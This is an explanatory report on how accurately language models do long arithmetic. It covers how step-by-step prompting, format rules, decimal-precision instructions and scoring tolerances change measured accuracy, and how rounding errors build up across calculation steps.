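Multiplication has improved a lot since 2025, though some of the improvement comes from longer working. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study from April, found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15 digits. Six months later, in Mohsenvand's test, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the three frontier models' perfect scores at 15 and 20 digits. The models in that test used their highest reasoning setting, so the gap between the two studies may reflect settings as much as progress.

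Gemini 3.1 Pro is a good example of what long working can achieve. Balter and colleagues found that it made no mistakes over the range of difficulty where the other models failed. It took more than an hour for each set of problems, while the others took minutes, and used at least ten times as many tokens. On a harder set, its accuracy began to drop at a difficulty of about 360, which corresponds to products like 1632178320 × 5683473970.

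An informal test also suggests rapid progress. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025) by sanand0, each model multiplied seven pairs of numbers, five times each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. But the product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has more digits than JavaScript's ordinary numbers can store exactly, so the test's answer key contained a rounded value. A correct reply may therefore have been marked wrong in 2025, and the older models were not retested after the key was corrected.

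A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out errors. A model that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. By the same reasoning, each frontier model's error rate over all 120 products in Mohsenvand's test, from two to 20 digits, is probably below about 2.5%, although it could be higher for the longest products.

Both tests included GPT OSS 120B, which makes them easier to compare. It got 87.2% of multiplications right in the 2025 test, where numbers had up to 15 digits. In Mohsenvand's test, it got every product of up to ten digits right, 16 of 20 at 15 digits and 3 of 20 at 20 digits. All the 20-digit failures were due to the token limit. The newest frontier models are clearly better at multiplication than GPT OSS, and probably better than GPT-5, which was wrong on 2.2% of the easier mix.

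There is much less evidence on division. Mohsenvand gave the frontier models only sums and products, and a model can multiply well and still divide poorly. GPT OSS got 87.2% of multiplications right but only 45.4% of divisions. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on long multiplication or division. GPT-5's 91.4% is still the best published result for a commercial model on division with long operands, although the newest models would probably beat it.

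## When does asking for steps add little or lower accuracy?

Writing out the steps can make a model much more accurate on long multiplication and division, but asking for steps often adds little and sometimes lowers accuracy. This tends to happen when the problem is easy enough to answer directly, when the model would write steps anyway, or when it miscalculates a step.

A simple formula shows why easy problems gain so little. Suppose that a model gets a share *d* of problems right with direct answers. Working corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

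(1 − *d*) × *f* − *d* × *s*

In a made-up example, working corrects 80% of the answers a model would get wrong directly (*f*) and spoils 3% of those it would get right (*s*). A model that gets half of the problems right directly then gains 38.5 percentage points from working, while a model that gets 98% right loses 1.3. With these values, working lowers accuracy once direct answers are right more than about 96% of the time.

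### Which kinds of question gain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared written working with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Written working raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with working and 56.1% without.

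They also ran 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on 20 test sets. The direct answers nearly always began within the first 60 characters of the reply, so little or no reasoning came before them. The table gives the average accuracy for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Written working |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
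| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Informal reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Even on the knowledge tests, the gains from asking for steps came mostly from mathematics. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's reply.

The mathematics row probably understates the gain from asking for steps, because one of the four test sets it averages is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either prompt, which is about what guessing among four options would give. On the other three sets, made up of word problems and competition questions, asking for steps raised average accuracy from about 22% to 59%.

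### Problems that are easy to answer directly

In tests by Wei and colleagues (2022), writing out the working did not improve the accuracy of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM on single-operation word problems, such as adding 7 bottle caps to a box of 7. PaLM got 94.1% right with or without working. GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%, a loss of about 12 problems out of 562, which could be chance. On the multi-step problems in MultiArith, working raised PaLM's accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. PaLM did about equally well on both sets with working, so its gains differed almost entirely because its direct answers were much less accurate on MultiArith.

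Wei and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model write only an equation before its answer. On two sets of short word problems, this gave LaMDA most of the gain it got from full working. On one of them, SVAMP, accuracy was 29.5% with direct answers, 35.1% with an equation and 36.7% with full working. A bare expression such as 7 × 8 is already written as arithmetic, so a step-by-step prompt can't help by turning words into an equation.

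In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vats, Min and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on bare arithmetic. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a Google DeepMind mathematics set with 500 problems of each type. One prompt told the model to solve the problem internally and return only the answer, and the other asked for steps.

| Type of problem | Answer only | Step by step | Change in points |
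|---|---|---|---|
| One addition or subtraction | 86.6% | 88.4% | +1.8 |
| Several additions and subtractions | 26.4% | 85.8% | +59.4 |
| One multiplication | 64.8% | 74.6% | +9.8 |
| One division | 60.4% | 44.8% | −15.6 |
| Several multiplications and divisions | 7.2% | 34.6% | +27.4 |
| All four operations mixed | 8.6% | 35.0% | +26.4 |

The top two rows differ as the formula predicts. GPT-4o could usually do one addition directly, so asking for steps made little difference (1.8 points, which is within the range of chance). It failed on most chains of additions unless it wrote out the steps.

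The loss on division is far too large to be chance, but it may come from a fault in scoring rather than worse arithmetic. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 0% on 13 of the 56 problem types, including four that ask only for "True" or "False", such as whether a number is prime. Guessing would get about half of those right, so a score of 0 out of 500 looks like the scoring program rejected the format of the replies, though Vats and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning interferes with such judgments. The same kind of fault could have affected the divisions. It could also have hidden some right answers in the other rows, in which case the gains reported there are too small.

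*Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does* found a similar pattern across 40 models from 2025 or earlier. It reports a practitioner's test by Anand, who also runs the LLM Mental Math test mentioned earlier under the name sanand0. Each model got the same multiplications in a plain wording and in ten altered ones, which included pleas, bribes, insults and "Think step by step." Only "Think step by step" raised accuracy, by 3.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.06. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time.

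Each model answered only ten problems per wording, which gives 400 comparisons for the step-by-step prompt. The prompt turned 31 wrong answers right and 17 right answers wrong, and it did not affect correctness in the other 352 comparisons. The net gain was 14 answers, or 3.5 points, which is no larger than the 3.5-point drop caused by an emotional plea irrelevant to the arithmetic. Even if no wording had any effect, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of ten independent wordings would reach a p-value of 0.06 or lower.

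The results by problem length are more informative but even less certain. Anand reports that the step-by-step prompt helped by 17 to 20% on problems of four to seven digits and lowered accuracy on single digits. On eight to ten digits, every wording scored about zero. If the ten problems were one of each length from one to ten digits, and the 17 to 20% means percentage points, the prompt would have added 27 to 32 right answers on four to seven digits. The overall gain was only 14, so the prompt would also have lost 13 to 18 right answers, nearly all on problems of one to three digits because scores on the longest problems were about zero. That would be a drop of 11 to 15 points on the shortest multiplications.

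Writing out steps seems unlikely to make so many models fail at multiplications this small. A scoring program that misreads longer replies would produce the same drop. This may have happened in MATH 401, where a step-by-step prompt lowered ChatGPT's score by 8 points.

### Models that already write steps

Asking for steps changes little when a model already writes out its working for calculations, as many do. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on eight models. One told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", one said "Think step by step.", and a default version added nothing. The researchers asked each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times with each prompt. These questions test PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry, not arithmetic.

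For the five models without a reasoning mode, the step-by-step prompt generally raised average accuracy over the direct prompt, by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, could be due to chance. Step-by-step replies took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 extra seconds.

But these gains are over a prompt that forbids written working. The models' default replies usually included some short working already, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that asking for steps had little effect on models that do this. This agrees with Ariel and colleagues' findings on word problems.

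The three models with a reasoning mode, which reason before replying whether or not the prompt asks for steps, gained even less. Asking for steps raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made replies 20% to 80% slower, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

Asking for steps can make a model's correct answers less consistent, which a single run would not show. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and counted the questions that a model got right every time. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% with the step-by-step prompt and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three models without a reasoning mode got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a reasoning mode, fell by 13.1%.

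Asking for steps can raise average accuracy while reducing the number of questions a model gets right in all 25 attempts. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly when it answers directly, but makes an error one time in 100 when it writes out steps. Its average accuracy on that question falls by one point, but its chance of 25 right answers in a row falls to 0.99²⁵, or 78%. Writing out steps can therefore fix many hard questions and still make easy ones less reliable, which matters for anyone who runs the same kind of sum thousands of times.

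GPT-4o behaved the same way on bare arithmetic. In a follow-up, Vats and colleagues gave it problems with several multiplications and divisions and varied the prompt. It got 14% right when told not to reason, 16% when given simple format instructions that didn't forbid reasoning, 56% when told to reason fully, and 74% with a simple prompt that mentioned neither steps nor answer format.

Vats and colleagues call this effect "format anxiety" and describe it as psychological. More likely, GPT-4o worked through the problem when the prompt left it free to, and answered straight away when the prompt specified the form of the answer. All the percentages in the follow-up are even, which suggests about 50 problems per prompt. With so few, the simple prompt's 18-point lead over the request for full reasoning could be chance, but the gap between 74% and 14% is too large to be chance.

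Anand tested each model on only ten problems, so the results for single models add little. With the step-by-step prompt, o3-mini solved three more problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved three fewer, although both were reasoning at the time. Three changes in the same direction out of ten problems happen by chance about a quarter of the time, and these were among the most extreme results from 40 models.

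### Steps with a miscalculation in them

A written solution can fail because the plan is wrong or because a calculation contains an error. In one GSM8K question, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, and Kelly says this is 20% too many. The correct plan is to treat 48 as 1.2 times Kelly's number, and the calculation is 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. A model that instead subtracts 20% of 48 gets 38.4, and a calculator would not correct this because the plan is wrong.

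Cheng and colleagues measured how much written working helps models write the expression for a word problem and how much it helps them calculate the answer. Across four models, it raised accuracy on whole word problems by an average of 62.8 points. The gain was 17.6 points when the model only had to write the expression, or 6.7 if letters replaced the numbers. It was 58.7 points when the model was given the finished expression, such as 12 × (50/60), and only had to calculate it. This is also good evidence that written working helps with bare expressions.

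If calculation is the weak point, a calculator should help a lot. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write out their working, then ran every equation in it through Python and carried the corrected results into later equations. The table shows accuracy with written working alone and after this correction. MAWPS is a collection of easier word problems that includes the single-operation set and MultiArith.

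| Model | GSM8K, working alone | GSM8K, with calculator | MAWPS, working alone | MAWPS, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.4% | 6.9% | 19.1% | 42.7% |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3% | 17.8% | 57.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9% | 49.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Codex | 63.1% | 65.4% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 58.6% | 93.3% | 93.5% |

The calculator more than doubled the weakest model's score on the easy problems, but it added only about two or three points for every model on GSM8K. The 50 wrong LaMDA solutions that Wei and colleagues read by hand show why. Only four were correct apart from the arithmetic. In one of the four, LaMDA had to count the thorns on 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, and it wrote that 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600. Another 17 solutions had arithmetic errors along with other mistakes that a calculator would not fix.

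Using a calculator to evaluate a model's equations can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. On ASDiv, a third set of word problems, PaLM's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.6% with a calculator. Wei and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one of their LaMDA solutions suggests how it could happen. In a problem where a third of 60 workers quit, LaMDA wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40". The result is right but the equation is wrong, so a calculator would return 59.67.

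These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues because Wei and colleagues started from solutions that already included written steps. In those solutions, the models had broken the arithmetic into steps such as 5 × 4. The stronger models almost always got these steps right, so most of the remaining errors were in planning.

Accuracy with written working also depends on the size of the numbers. Sprague and colleagues tested models on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same questions with larger numbers. With written working, GPT-4o got 95.8% of the GSM8K questions right but 60.3% of the GSM8K-Hard questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96.1% to 50.8%. Both versions can be solved with the same plan, so much of the drop must come from calculation, although the models may also have seen some of the original questions in training.

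Sprague and colleagues also tested planning separately from carrying out the plan. They had models write a plan for each problem as a short Python program, then either state the answer at once, work through the program step by step, or leave it to Python to run. Stating the answer straight after the plan gave only a small part of the gain from written steps. Working through the program did much better, but running it in Python was more accurate for most models and test sets, even though a program that failed to run counted as a wrong answer. For logic problems, a theorem prover replaced Python and also did better than written steps. Sprague and colleagues call written steps "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers.

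Asking for steps also fails when a model can't write sensible ones. In 2022, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters wrote steps that were fluent but illogical. Writing steps lowered the accuracy of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters from 13.5% to 3.9% on the single-operation problems. Training has since changed this. By 2024, writing steps raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, one of the largest gains among the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested.

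### Choosing a prompt by problem size and model

Asking for steps is rarely useful for a single small operation, such as 147 + 255 or 78 × 64. Most recent models get these right without steps, so the prompt mainly makes the reply longer and makes a program that reads the answer more likely to pick the wrong number.

Steps matter most for an expression with several operations, or a multiplication with about four to seven digits, when the model has no reasoning mode or the mode is off. The most important thing is not to forbid steps, either with "answer only" or with strict rules about the form of the reply. Adding "think step by step" may improve accuracy little over a plain question, because the model may write steps anyway, but it takes only a few seconds longer. Saying how small the steps should be may also help, though none of these studies tested that.

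Asking for steps probably isn't worthwhile with a model that always reasons. The evidence for this is limited, because Meincke and colleagues tested science questions, Anand had ten problems per model, and the newest models in either test came out around May 2025. But the effects they found were small and went in both directions, whereas a higher reasoning setting greatly improved GPT-5's accuracy on long multiplications. If a reasoning model gets a calculation wrong, raising its reasoning setting is more likely to help than adding a sentence to the prompt.

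When the numbers are long and every digit has to be right, the best choice is to have the model write the calculation as code and run it. The request should say so, since a model with a code tool doesn't always use it. Code only does the arithmetic, and the model can still set up a word problem incorrectly, so the program is worth reading. For example, to find the number that gives 48 after a 20% increase, it should divide 48 by 1.2, not subtract 20% from 48.

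## What changed when a model was told to give four decimal places?

ChatGPT's total score on MATH 401 hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues ran the test three times with the prompt "Calculate:", varying the system message. ChatGPT got 74% of the problems right with no system message, 75% with "You are an accurate calculator.", and 74% with that sentence plus a request to calculate to four decimal places. The request for decimals seems to have helped on some kinds of problem and hurt on others, but the differences are so small that chance could explain most of them.

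### The three system messages

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the average relative error in brackets.

| Type of problem | Problems | No message | Calculator message | Calculator message with four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's equation | 1 | 100% (0.00) | 100% (0.00) | 100% (0.00) |
| Addition and subtraction | 150 | 97% (0.00) | 96% (0.00) | 93% (0.01) |
| Multiplication and division | 100 | 69% (0.20) | 69% (0.01) | 71% (0.01) |
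| Powers | 50 | 50% (0.24) | 50% (0.32) | 50% (0.27) |
| Irrational numbers | 25 | 64% (1.73) | 72% (0.56) | 84% (0.11) |
| Long expressions | 25 | 68% (0.19) | 64% (0.46) | 60% (0.59) |
| Trigonometry | 25 | 44% (1.21) | 48% (0.96) | 44% (1.40) |
| Logarithms | 25 | 56% (0.80) | 60% (0.04) | 56% (0.01) |
| All | 401 | 74% (0.33) | 75% (0.14) | 74% (0.14) |

The two runs with a system message differ only in the request for decimals, so the difference in their scores is the effect of that request. With it, ChatGPT got two more of the 100 multiplications and divisions right, and three more of the 25 problems with e or π. It got one fewer right in each of the long-expression, trigonometry and logarithm groups, and four or five fewer of the 150 additions and subtractions. Overall, it gained five right answers and lost seven or eight.

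ChatGPT's replies vary from one run to the next, so some answers would have changed even if the message had stayed the same. The gain on e and π could be luck. If exactly three answers changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time. Yuan and colleagues write that asking for four decimal places "will improve its accuracy in multiplication and division", but they base that claim on two arithmetic problems.

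The model lost the most correct answers on additions, and Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this loss. Most of these sums have whole-number answers, so they don't need decimals. The scoring program may have caused some of the losses, because it would read a reply ending in "rounded to 4 decimal places" as 4. Such a misreading usually adds close to 1 to the total relative error, and the total for additions is only about 1.5, so misreadings probably explain one or two of the losses.

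### Why 1.15 fails and 1.148 passes

Asking for four decimal places seemed likely to improve accuracy, because the program's tolerance of 0.001 had made it reject some divisions that ChatGPT got right to two decimal places.

For 70 ÷ 61 = 1.14754, the reply 1.15 fails although it is correctly rounded, while 1.148 and 1.1475 both pass. An answer correctly rounded to three decimal places always passes because it is off by at most 0.0005. An answer rounded to two places can be off by up to 0.005. If third decimals are evenly spread, a two-place answer passes about one time in five, when the third decimal of the true value is 0 or 9. For e + π = 5.8598, the reply 5.86 is off by only 0.0002 and passes. For log₁₀(797) = 2.9015, the reply 2.90 is off by 0.0015 and fails.

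Some quotients are exact at two decimals, such as 42 ÷ 8 = 5.25. This is true for about 17% of the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100. A model that always rounded to two places would pass about a third of the divisions, or eight of 25. ChatGPT passed 20 of 25 with no system message, so it must usually have given at least three decimals, although the prompt didn't ask for them.

The precision instruction had few errors to fix. With no message, ChatGPT missed 31 of the 100 multiplications and divisions. Of these, 25 were products of numbers up to 100,000, which are whole numbers, so more decimal places wouldn't help. The other six were five divisions and one small product. The calculator message also gave 69%, and if the misses were similar, the instruction could have fixed about six answers. The number of correct answers rose by two.

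The same effect complicates the comparison with GPT-4, which got all 25 divisions right when asked for four decimals, while ChatGPT got 80% right without that request. Some of GPT-4's lead in division may therefore be due to the request. But even if both of the answers ChatGPT gained with it were divisions, ChatGPT would have reached only about 22 of 25.

### Other scoring rules

How much a precision instruction helps depends on the scoring rule. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, uses a language model to check answers for rounding errors. Answers with one decimal place may be off by up to 0.05, and answers with two or more may be off by up to 0.005. The table applies three scoring rules to possible replies to 70 ÷ 61.

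| Reply | Error | Tolerance of 0.001 | Exact match to four decimals | Tolerance set by the reply's decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0475 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1.15 | 0.0025 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1.148 | 0.0005 | right | wrong | right |
| 1.1475 | 0.00004 | right | right | right |
| 1.1512 | 0.0037 | wrong | wrong | right |

Under the medical rule, asking for four decimals can't turn a correctly rounded answer from wrong to right, because that answer already counts as right. The rule is more lenient about sensible rounding, but it also accepts 1.1512, whose last two digits are wrong.

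A scoring rule can also change which model looks best. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored 12 models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation in several ways. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% when a program compared the text of each answer with a reference, and from 87% to 95% when a language model judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last in the text comparison but tied for first when an answer counted if either method accepted it. The text comparison also rejected eight of the 44 answers that a second human annotator gave to numerical questions. Pall checked all eight and found that they agreed with the reference in substance, differing only in things like units, currency symbols or the working shown.

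The simplest remedy is to state the precision that the scorer will check. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gave models 336 arithmetic expressions and told them to respond only with the answer, usually rounded to three decimal places. The scoring required an exact match. When numbers were written the American way, as in 922,436.38, nearly all the errors were wrong calculations. If the prompt states the precision, answering 1.15 where the scorer requires 1.148 is a failure to follow the instruction, whereas in MATH 401 without the message it is a reasonable answer to a question that didn't specify the precision.

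### Decimals that ChatGPT could not compute

Asking for four decimal places did not improve ChatGPT's accuracy on logarithms. It got 11 of the 25 wrong, compared with ten when given the calculator message. Yuan and colleagues found that ChatGPT could predict logarithms to within two decimal places. If it had known the further digits and merely left them out, asking for four should have corrected several of the ten wrong answers.

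The likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote more digits without calculating them accurately. For log₁₀(797), a good first estimate is log₁₀(800), or 2.9031. The true value is 2.9015, because 797 is slightly smaller than 800, and finding the difference takes another calculation. A model that stops at 2.9031 gives four decimal places as instructed, but its answer is 0.0016 too high.

The relative error for logarithms had already fallen to 0.04 with the calculator message, and it fell to 0.01 with the request for decimals. So the wrong answers were mostly close, but few of the extra digits were accurate enough to meet the tolerance. Four decimals can be worse than two for someone using the number, because writing 2.9031 instead of 2.90 implies more precision than the answer has.

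### Fewer explanations

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tried to explain its calculation when there was no system message and gave only the answer when there was one. Shorter replies would raise the score by being easier for the program to read, but on long expressions they may lower it by leaving out working that the model needs.

The first effect is clearest in multiplication and division. The calculator message cut the average relative error from 0.20 to 0.01, but accuracy stayed at 69%, so the message did not make ChatGPT better at multiplying. Over 100 problems, the total error fell from about 20 to about 1. Two replies without a number, each counted as an error of 10, would be enough to explain the drop. Over all 401 problems, the average error fell from 0.33 to 0.14 with the calculator message and stayed at 0.14 with the request for decimals.

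With the calculator message alone, two of 401 replies (0.5%) contained no number. When the prompt also asked for four decimal places, every reply contained one. This change can account for at most two of the five right answers that ChatGPT gained. In some of the replies without a number, ChatGPT had probably mistaken e for a variable, and asking for e + π to four decimal places makes it clear that e is a number.

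On the long expressions, accuracy fell from 68% to 64% with the calculator message and to 60% with the request for decimals. Each step is a difference of one problem, so accuracy alone shows very little. The relative error rose more clearly, from 0.19 to 0.46 to 0.59. Averaged over the wrong answers only, it rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 to 1.5, so with either instruction the average wrong answer was off by more than the size of the true value. Errors that large look more like guesses at a whole expression than slips in single digits, which would fit a model that had stopped writing its working. But each rise is small enough that one very wrong answer could have caused it.

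ChatGPT probably still wrote out its working for many long expressions when it had a system message, despite the claim that it gave only answers. Its direct answers to long expressions were very likely to be wrong, as mentioned earlier, yet with a system message it got at least 60% of these expressions right. GPT-4o, a better model, got only 8.6% of expressions with all four operations right when Vats and colleagues asked it for the answer alone, although the numbers in that test may have been harder. The claim that ChatGPT gave only answers is therefore probably true mostly of the easier problems.

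GPT-4 received the same request and still wrote steps for every long expression, so asking for four decimal places doesn't always stop a model from showing its work. But the request may have had less influence on GPT-4 if it was entered in the chat page rather than as a system message.

### GPT-4o and the format rules

Vats and colleagues gave GPT-4o many more output instructions. When the prompt had seven format rules and told the model to return only the final answer, GPT-4o got 28.83% of all 28,000 problems right. When the prompt had nearly the same rules but told the model to show its steps, it got 39.02%. Because the rules barely differed, the 10-point gap mostly measures the effect of having the model show its steps.

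The measured gap between the answer-only and step-by-step prompts is probably too small. GPT-4o scored 0% on 13 types with the step-by-step prompt, which looks like a scoring fault. On the other 43 types, its accuracy was 28.3% with the answer-only prompt and 50.8% with the step-by-step prompt, a gain of more than 22 points.

This study is not evidence about precision instructions, because its rules for the form of the answer, though strict, set no number of decimal places. They require the exact number, with fractions where appropriate ("1/2", not "0.5") and square roots in symbols instead of decimal approximations. For 70 ÷ 61, a model can follow these rules by replying 70/61, without doing any division. That reply would break the rules in the prompt from *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, which requires a decimal, not a fraction.

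The fraction rule could also explain why GPT-4o did so much worse on division when it wrote out steps. A model that divides step by step naturally ends up with a decimal. If the scorer required a fraction, it would have marked 1.1475 wrong and 70/61 right. Vats and colleagues don't show the replies, so this is only a guess.

The smaller follow-up gives better evidence that format rules make models show less of their working. It covered five types of problem besides those with several multiplications and divisions, and it included a prompt without any format rules.

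| Type of problem | No format rules | Simple format rules | Reasoning banned | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots of polynomials | 20% | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| *n*th term of a sequence | 62% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| Several multiplications and divisions | 66% | 16% | 14% | 56% |
| Simplifying square roots | 42% | 4% | 2% | 52% |
| Converting between number bases | 64% | 8% | 8% | 62% |
| Sorting calculated values | 6% | 14% | 28% | 76% |

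In five of the six types, simple format rules and a ban on reasoning gave accuracies within two points of each other. This fits the earlier explanation that GPT-4o answered straight away when the prompt specified the form of the answer, but Vats and colleagues did not report the length of the replies, which would have settled the question. Sorting is the exception, perhaps because a sorted list is hard for a program to read unless the prompt specifies its form.

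### JSON and other strict formats

More recent studies have measured how format instructions affect longer replies. Many of them use JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, with answers given either freely or in one of four formats. Requesting a format usually lowered accuracy. Asking Qwen3-8B for JSON lowered its mathematics accuracy by about 9 points. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and put the answer into the format in a second request.

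*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much the loss of accuracy depends on the room a model has to write out its working. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard competition problems when it could write freely. It solved 51% when it had to reply in valid JSON with no particular content required, a drop that could be chance. It solved 10% under forced function calling, where it had to reply by filling in the inputs of a program and typically did so without reasoning first.

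Shorter working explains only part of the loss. With a long instruction that required separate JSON fields for the known values, the approach and the steps, GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens than in its free-form replies (852 against 752) but got 34% right. Fan argues that models near the limit of their ability struggle to reason and follow a format at the same time. Letting the model reason first and write the JSON afterwards recovered most of the loss, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

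Studies differ on how much the request itself lowers accuracy. Verma found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three models. Software that forced every token to fit the format did more harm, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.3 points. Newer commercial models also lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano when the prompt only asked for a format. Fan measured a 36-point drop for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on harder problems, with a much longer format instruction and a token limit that cut off many replies.

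A request for four decimal places restricts a model far less than any of these instructions. It doesn't require fields or ban explanations, and a model can satisfy it after a page of working. Small changes in wording can still matter, though. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence asking for the final answer, the change reversed which of two models gained more from a step-by-step prompt in 13% of pairs on GSM8K, but in only 1% of pairs with forced answers. A request for decimals may therefore make some models write less, particularly next to a sentence that calls the model a calculator, but none of these studies tested the request separately.

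### Which effects are established

Because MATH 401 accepts answers only within a set tolerance, a model that rounds to two decimals will fail most non-terminating divisions, which it would pass with three correct decimals. It is unknown how many of ChatGPT's answers passed only because of the request for four decimals, but it can't be many, since the run with the request had only five more right answers in the groups that improved. The measured number of replies without a number fell from two to none.

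The idea that ChatGPT skipped its working on long expressions is an inference. Yuan and colleagues read the replies and reported that it explained less when it had a system message, but they published no count of how often it skipped the steps on these 25 problems. Even if it did skip them, the calculator sentence is at least as likely a cause as the request for decimals. Adding that sentence reduced the number of correct long expressions by one, and adding the request for decimals reduced it by one more.

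## Where should rounding happen, and do models follow rounding instructions?

(70 ÷ 61) × 85 is 97.5410 to four decimal places. A model that works step by step has to write the quotient, 1.147540983…, and stop at some decimal place before it multiplies by 85.

| Quotient written down | Product with 85 | Error | Within 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 97.75 | 0.209 | no |
| 1.1475 | 97.5375 | 0.0035 | no |
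| 1.14754 | 97.5409 | 0.00008 | yes |
| 1.147541 | 97.540985 | 0.000001 | yes |

A model that applied "four decimal places" to every step would write the quotient as 1.1475 and get 97.5375. That answer would fail under MATH 401's tolerance of 0.001, although the model followed the instruction and multiplied correctly. Using 1.14754 gives 97.5409, which passes under that tolerance but would still fail an exact match to four decimals because the correct answer is 97.5410.

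A precision instruction should therefore apply only to the final answer. The system message that asked ChatGPT to calculate to four decimal places did not specify whether intermediate results should also be rounded. This probably did little harm in MATH 401, where most problems have one operation and so no intermediate result to round.

A model can sometimes avoid the problem by reordering the steps. Here it can multiply first (70 × 85 = 5,950) and then divide by 61, so it only has to round at the end.

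### How much error a partial result can carry

Suppose a model writes *x* + *e* where the exact partial result is *x*, and then multiplies by *m*. It gets *mx* + *me*, so the error has grown *m* times. To keep the final error within a tolerance *T*, the error in the partial result must satisfy

|*e*| ≤ *T* ÷ |*m*|

For the example above, that is 0.001 ÷ 85, or about 0.000012. Rounding to four decimal places can cause an error of up to 0.00005, which is too large. Rounding to five can cause an error of at most 0.000005, so five places are always enough when the multiplier is 85. Fewer places are sometimes enough. For example, 42 ÷ 8 is exactly 5.25, so rounding it to two places causes no error.

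Adding an exact number leaves a rounding error unchanged, and dividing by a number larger than 1 shrinks it. If a calculation adds two rounded partial results, their errors can also add up, so each error should be at most half the tolerance.

Early rounding causes much larger errors when the rounded number is raised to a power. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, asked five chatbots what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27. The balance is multiplied by 1 + 0.05/52 = 1.000961538… each week for 78 weeks, so a small relative error in this factor becomes about 78 times as large in the final balance. Rounding the factor to four decimals (1.0010) gives $54,054.03, which is $162 too much. Even rounding to six decimals (1.000962) gives $1.94 too much. DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, which is $1.82 too low, and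 Herambourg and colleagues attributed the error to precision or rounding.

*A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* (2026) sets out the standard way numerical analysts bound rounding error in long calculations. Each rounded operation gives the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most a small constant *u*. After *n* such factors, the relative error is at most (1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1, or about *n* × *u*. When each result is rounded to *p* significant digits, *u* is 5 × 10⁻ᵖ. Ten multiplications rounded to four significant digits could therefore be off by about 0.5%, which on 97.54 is almost 0.5. With eight digits, the error would be at most 0.00005.

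This estimate can fail for subtraction when the two numbers are close and at least one has already been rounded. For example, 70 ÷ 61 − 1.147 is about 0.000541, but a model that first rounds 70 ÷ 61 to 1.1475 gets 0.0005, an error of nearly 8%.

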